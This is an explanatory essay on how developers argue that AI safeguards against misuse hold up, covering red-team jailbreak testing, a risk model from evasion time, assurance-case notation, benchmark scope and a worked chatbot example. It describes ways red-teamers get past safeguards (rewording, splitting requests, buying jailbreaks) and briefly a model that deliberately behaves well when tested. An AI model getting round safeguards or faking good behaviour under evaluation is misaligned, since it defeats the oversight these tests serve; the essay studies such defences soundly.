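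For the first claim, experts write requests for every stage of the route, in the proportions that a real attacker would need. They keep the requests secret from the people who build the safeguards. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the developer can use milder ones but must show that these are a fair substitute.

The safety case makes no separate claim about Portuguese or the past tense, so only the third claim covers an untested wording. That claim relies on the harder-test premise that a more skilled person would find the same wording or something equally quick. The red team can paraphrase a request, split it up, add text around it, and combine fragments of answers from any number of conversations.

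An outsider could check much of the evidence for the third claim. The developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them large sums for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. These facts show that each red-teamer is able and motivated, but not that a small team will think of everything that thousands of novices might, especially if the novices share what they find. Clymer and colleagues partly deal with this by adding a public bounty programme and letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets.

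The second claim is weaker than it looks because the tested safeguards recover faster than the deployed ones. The developer retrains the deployed safeguards only once a day, but in the test it also retrains them whenever a red-teamer gets three requests answered. Without the extra retraining, a red-teamer with one good jailbreak could get the whole list answered in an afternoon, which would be more than a novice could use. The difference is harmless only if a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day, which is supported by expert judgement.

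For the fourth claim, the developer argues that tests and real use are so similar that only a few unusual causes could make the model behave very differently in the two. These include sabotaged training data and a model that deliberately behaves well when tested. The developer dismisses the second partly because models did not seem able to keep up the pretence reliably. That judgement dates from 2025, and a developer would need to check it again for each new model.

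### From evasion time to risk

The red team's results are curves that show how many requests each person got answered after a given amount of time. To turn time into risk, Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected harm per year as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average harm from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. Experts estimate a, D and f. They also estimate p for a world without the assistant and, using tests of its abilities, for a world where it has no safeguards. The safeguards then delay the attacker:

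$$p_{\text{safeguards}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{no safeguards}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker would make per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. An attacker who needs 50 answers over ten weeks with an unprotected assistant therefore needs ten weeks plus E(50) with a protected one.

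For example, suppose ten people a year make an attempt, the time before they give up is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten weeks, and those who finish the work have a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Share who persist that long | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 1.8% | 0.018 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 37% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
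| Safeguards that take 20 weeks to evade | 30 | 5.0% | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| The same safeguards after someone finds a faster attack | 20 | 14% | 0.14 | 0.12 |

In this model, the safeguards remove about 91% of the added risk. An untested variant increases the remaining added risk only if it saves the attacker time. A variant that halves the evasion time makes that remaining risk nearly four times as large.

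Variation in how long red-teamers take to evade the safeguards also affects the estimated risk. If half of them needed 10 weeks and half needed 30, the average would still be 20 weeks, but the added risk would be 0.059 instead of 0.031. Clymer and colleagues therefore use the whole distribution of times in the model.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes that the assistant helps attackers only by saving them time, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. The researchers say some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose each one to err on the side of caution.

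### A month to correct a failure

The case accepts that someone could bypass the safeguards. The developer promises to keep red-teaming after release and to correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. It can improve the safeguards or, in extreme cases, restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless, to check whether dealing with it within a month is fast enough. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use the answers. They describe the one-month period as arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on invented inputs. If both figures were right, the developer would have two months to discover the jailbreak and one to deal with it.

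The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. That assumption is doubtful for a jailbreak that spreads on social media, since easy access could attract people who would otherwise never have tried. A repair may also fail to stop the next attack, as happened repeatedly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Restricting access is more dependable, and a company can do it quickly, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5.

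Clymer and colleagues admit that their approach suits some harms better than others. If there are many routes to harm, experts will struggle to write a representative set of requests, and the developer may have to justify using an easy task as a stand-in. The approach also works poorly for harms that need only a few requests, because E(r) may be only a few hours, and for harms that take only days, because a month is too long to wait. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open problem, a serious gap for hacking, which is the subject of the disputes over Fable 5 and Sol.

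### Writing the limits into the argument

Safety engineers have standard ways to record where an argument applies and what it assumes. Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing arguments, puts claims in boxes called goals and references to evidence in circles called solutions. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) also defines two elements that are useful for stating limits. A context defines or restricts the scope of a claim, for example "version 3.2 of the chatbot, typed questions only". An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Both apply to the whole argument beneath the claim, so an author who restricts the top claim to typed questions can't later use that claim to cover photos.

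Authors sometimes put an assumption in a context box, which makes a doubtful premise look like a definition. The standard gives the example of a claim that a system has no common-cause failures. For the publisher's chatbot, "English and Portuguese" is context, but "Readers are no more skilled than our testers" is an assumption, because it could be false without any change to the system or the test.

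A critic can also use the notation to attach a challenge to any box or arrow. The standard warns critics not to challenge evidence that is itself valid when the problem is what the author infers from it. For example, a critic should accept the result of FAR.AI's July test of Sol and challenge the arrow from that result to any broader claim about Sol.

A challenge of this kind is called a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false although its evidence is true. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to manage defeaters in one method for writing safety cases. Anyone who doubts part of a case attaches the doubt to it, and somebody has to investigate. If the defeater is wrong, the case stands and the refutation stays on file for later reviewers. If it is right, the developer must change the case, and perhaps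 the system, or explicitly accept a residual risk small enough to tolerate. Until the defeater is resolved, the claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

Their example is a newly installed light. An electrician argues that it works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A defeater for this argument is that one of them may soon fail, which the electrician's list leaves out. The three tests were accurate, but the conclusion is unsupported until the electrician deals with that possibility. The publisher is in the same position if its testers tried translations and invented scenes and a critic points out that nobody tried splitting the question into parts.

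Bloomfield and colleagues also give a simple rule for combining uncertain claims, which is to add up the doubts. The tree by Clymer and colleagues ends in ten separate claims, not counting the final comparison with the threshold. If experts were 95% sure of each, the doubts would add up to 50%. The true confidence could be much higher than 50% if the same few problems would undermine several claims at once. But reaching 95% overall under this rule would require 99.5% confidence in each claim. Expert judgement that seems solid for each claim can therefore give weak support to the whole case.

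Eliminative argumentation builds the safety case around defeaters, which are reasons the safety claim might be false. The team starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute each way that could be true. Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that a theory could be established by refuting every reason to doubt it. The method is good at countering confirmation bias because it makes the team spend its time imagining failures. But it works only if the list of possible failures is complete, so it has the same weakness as a list of attack families. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive case with defeaters attached, and use elimination for particular steps.

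### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without enough of the practice that made it useful in other industries. They mainly criticise general frameworks from 2024, one of which also had Clymer as lead author, but several of their points apply to the misuse case too.

Their main objection is that these cases begin when the model is finished. Aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. A safety case should likewise begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Starting earlier could help with untested variants, because a development decision, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data, can make tested and untested variants fail for the same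 reason. Clymer and colleagues mention this option but consider its effectiveness an open question, partly because much of the same knowledge has harmless uses.

Feakins and colleagues also found a claim in an earlier AI safety case that had evidence directly beneath it but no argument that the evidence was sufficient. The misuse case has the same problem, since its only support for the claim "the dataset of requests is representative" is the words "expert assessment". A reader can't tell how the experts decided or what would change their minds.

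A third worry is "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the company has made. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has raised a similar concern and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

AI researchers had partly anticipated these criticisms. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier papers briefly discuss the whole life of a system. The misuse case also has a detailed plan for what happens after release, so the criticism that it starts late is fairer than the criticism that it stops at deployment.

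A safety case can follow better engineering practice and still lack a premise it needs. In Feakins and colleagues' own example argument, one piece of evidence that written rules limit dangerous answers is the number of hours red-teamers needed to find a jailbreak. They leave the number blank, but whatever it is, the argument would also need a premise about how future attackers compare with those red-teamers.

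### How published tests state their scope

MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, says its draft jailbreak benchmark is only in English, covers single messages, and uses an automated grader that makes too many mistakes for high-stakes decisions. The test compared 39 text models with and without jailbreaks, using 1,200 prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, and 35 of the models got lower grades under attack. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) call results from the safety benchmark that the jailbreak benchmark builds on "indicators, not guarantees". They recommend further testing where the scope has gaps, and retesting after a model is updated or a new class of attack appears.

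Even this scope statement is unclear about language. MLCommons lists cross-language attacks among those it tested, although the evaluation is in English only. Perhaps the attacks used other languages and the grader judged only English answers. A clearer statement would give the language of the request, the attack and the answer separately.

The grader's errors also affect the main result, which is how much less safe a model becomes under attack. MLCommons reports that 17.1% of its verdicts are wrong in the "false safe" direction and 29.7% in the "false unsafe" direction. If these are the shares of unsafe and safe responses that the grader misjudges, and they stay the same under attack, then

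$$\text{measured drop} = (1-0.171-0.297)\times\text{true drop}\approx 0.53\times\text{true drop}$$

A true drop of 20 percentage points would be measured as about 11. MLCommons uses the same grader for both tests to make them comparable, but that doesn't remove this error.

Timm and colleagues limit their conclusions to widely accessible jailbreaks in the families they tested. They also propose a minimum standard that requires developers to have reasonable safeguards against a designated set of such jailbreaks. Several leading models did not meet this standard when the paper was published. The standard is a useful test of basic security, but it isn't designed to establish how a model would fare against attacks invented later.

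GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) recommends that developers break down results by type of biological risk and report how many harmless requests the safeguards refuse. They should also report how easily testers can bypass the safeguards, how capable the model remains when they do, and how the company will revise its assessment when new findings emerge. According to the report, current tests mostly examine safeguards on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release, which Clymer and colleagues' case relies on heavily. These recommendations would make results much easier to compare, but a developer could follow them all without explaining why the results should apply to untested attacks.

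### Rewriting a claim

Suppose the publisher wants to write on its website, "Our chatbot never gives away an ending." In September 2026, it paid 20 testers to spend 40 hours each on 30 novels. No one found a method that worked on more than half of the novels, but five testers each got the chatbot to give away one ending, so the claim is false.

The publisher could write instead, "Our testers found no method that gets the chatbot to give away most endings." That is true, but a reader might assume that the testers tried photos, speech and every language. A third statement avoids this by adding what they tried: "by rewording, translation, invented scenes or gradual escalation, in questions typed in English or Portuguese on our website". A fourth adds the chatbot's version, the date, and the 40 hours each tester spent.

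The fourth version is an accurate description of the test, but customers want to know about readers. To say anything about them, the publisher has to add its bridging premises, and it should then also say what nobody tested and what would make it withdraw the claim:

> A reader working alone for up to 40 hours, typing questions in English or Portuguese on our website, will probably not find a method that gets version 3.2 of the chatbot to reveal most of our endings. In September 2026, 20 paid testers each spent 40 hours trying rewording, translation, invented scenes and gradual escalation on 30 novels. None found such a method, but five got a single ending. We assume that readers are no more skilled than the testers and that the 30 novels are typical of our catalogue. We have not tested other languages, coded messages or questions split between conversations, and readers may be able to work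 out an ending from several harmless answers. We will withdraw this claim if we change the model or its filters, accept photos or speech, or learn of a method that works on more than half of the 30 novels. Otherwise it expires on 31 March 2027.

The first sentence covers only one reader working alone because the evidence doesn't support a broader claim. Even if the publisher chose its 20 testers at random, by the rule of three, up to 14% of similar people could still succeed. If a thousand of them tried, one could well find a method and post it online. The publisher can't rule this out with 20 testers, so it promises to act when it learns of a method, much as the developer does in Clymer and colleagues' paper.

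In Goal Structuring Notation, the version, languages, website and dates would go into context boxes, the two premises into assumption boxes, and the September test into a solution. The untested attacks are defeaters that the publisher hasn't yet answered. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, the publisher would have to investigate each one or justify accepting it as a residual risk before calling the case complete.

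### Is such a claim too hedged to use?

This answer may frustrate a customer who asked whether the chatbot gives away endings. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns in its standard that a claim such as "The system is safe on Tuesdays" may be too narrow to justify approving a system, and that "some hazards have been identified" is easy to support but of little interest. A developer can also hedge a claim so heavily that no later attack could prove it wrong.

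Whether there are too many qualifications depends on what the customer wants to do. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates how much confidence a decision requires from how much an argument provides, and we can treat scope the same way. A library whose visitors will type questions in English on the publisher's website can ignore most of the exclusions. A phone company putting the chatbot into a Spanish voice assistant can't, because nobody has tested Spanish or speech. It can pay for those tests, leave out the voice feature, or knowingly accept the risk. The original slogan would have encouraged both customers to buy the chatbot without asking whether the tests covered their use.

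Another way to help decision-makers is to put the uncertainty into a cautious risk estimate and release the model if the estimate is below a threshold, as Clymer and colleagues do. This gives a clearer decision than a paragraph of exclusions, but the estimate can depend heavily on an expert's guess. In the example with invented numbers, raising the average time that attackers persist from 10 weeks to 15 more than doubles the added risk, from 0.031 to 0.066 successes a year, even though the safeguard test results stay the same. Choosing the most cautious value for every input could force the developer to restrict a model that is safe enough, which Clymer and colleagues call "crying wolf". The assumptions need to accompany the estimate, because decision-makers can't otherwise tell whether it reflects the tests or the guesses.

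The objection is most persuasive when the exclusions cover things that users will obviously do. If a chatbot is sold worldwide and the claim covers only English, the customer learns very little about how safe it is for most of its users. But removing the qualification wouldn't help, because the developer would still have no evidence about the other languages. The developer has to collect that evidence or limit where it sells the product.

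Of the qualifications in a safety case, the conditions for withdrawing a claim help most with decisions, because they establish in advance what should happen when someone finds a new attack. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes government officials improvising amid fears that people could get around Fable's safeguards. If Anthropic and the government had agreed beforehand on which findings would justify a suspension, they would have had a common standard for judging Amazon's report, though they might still have disagreed about how serious it was.
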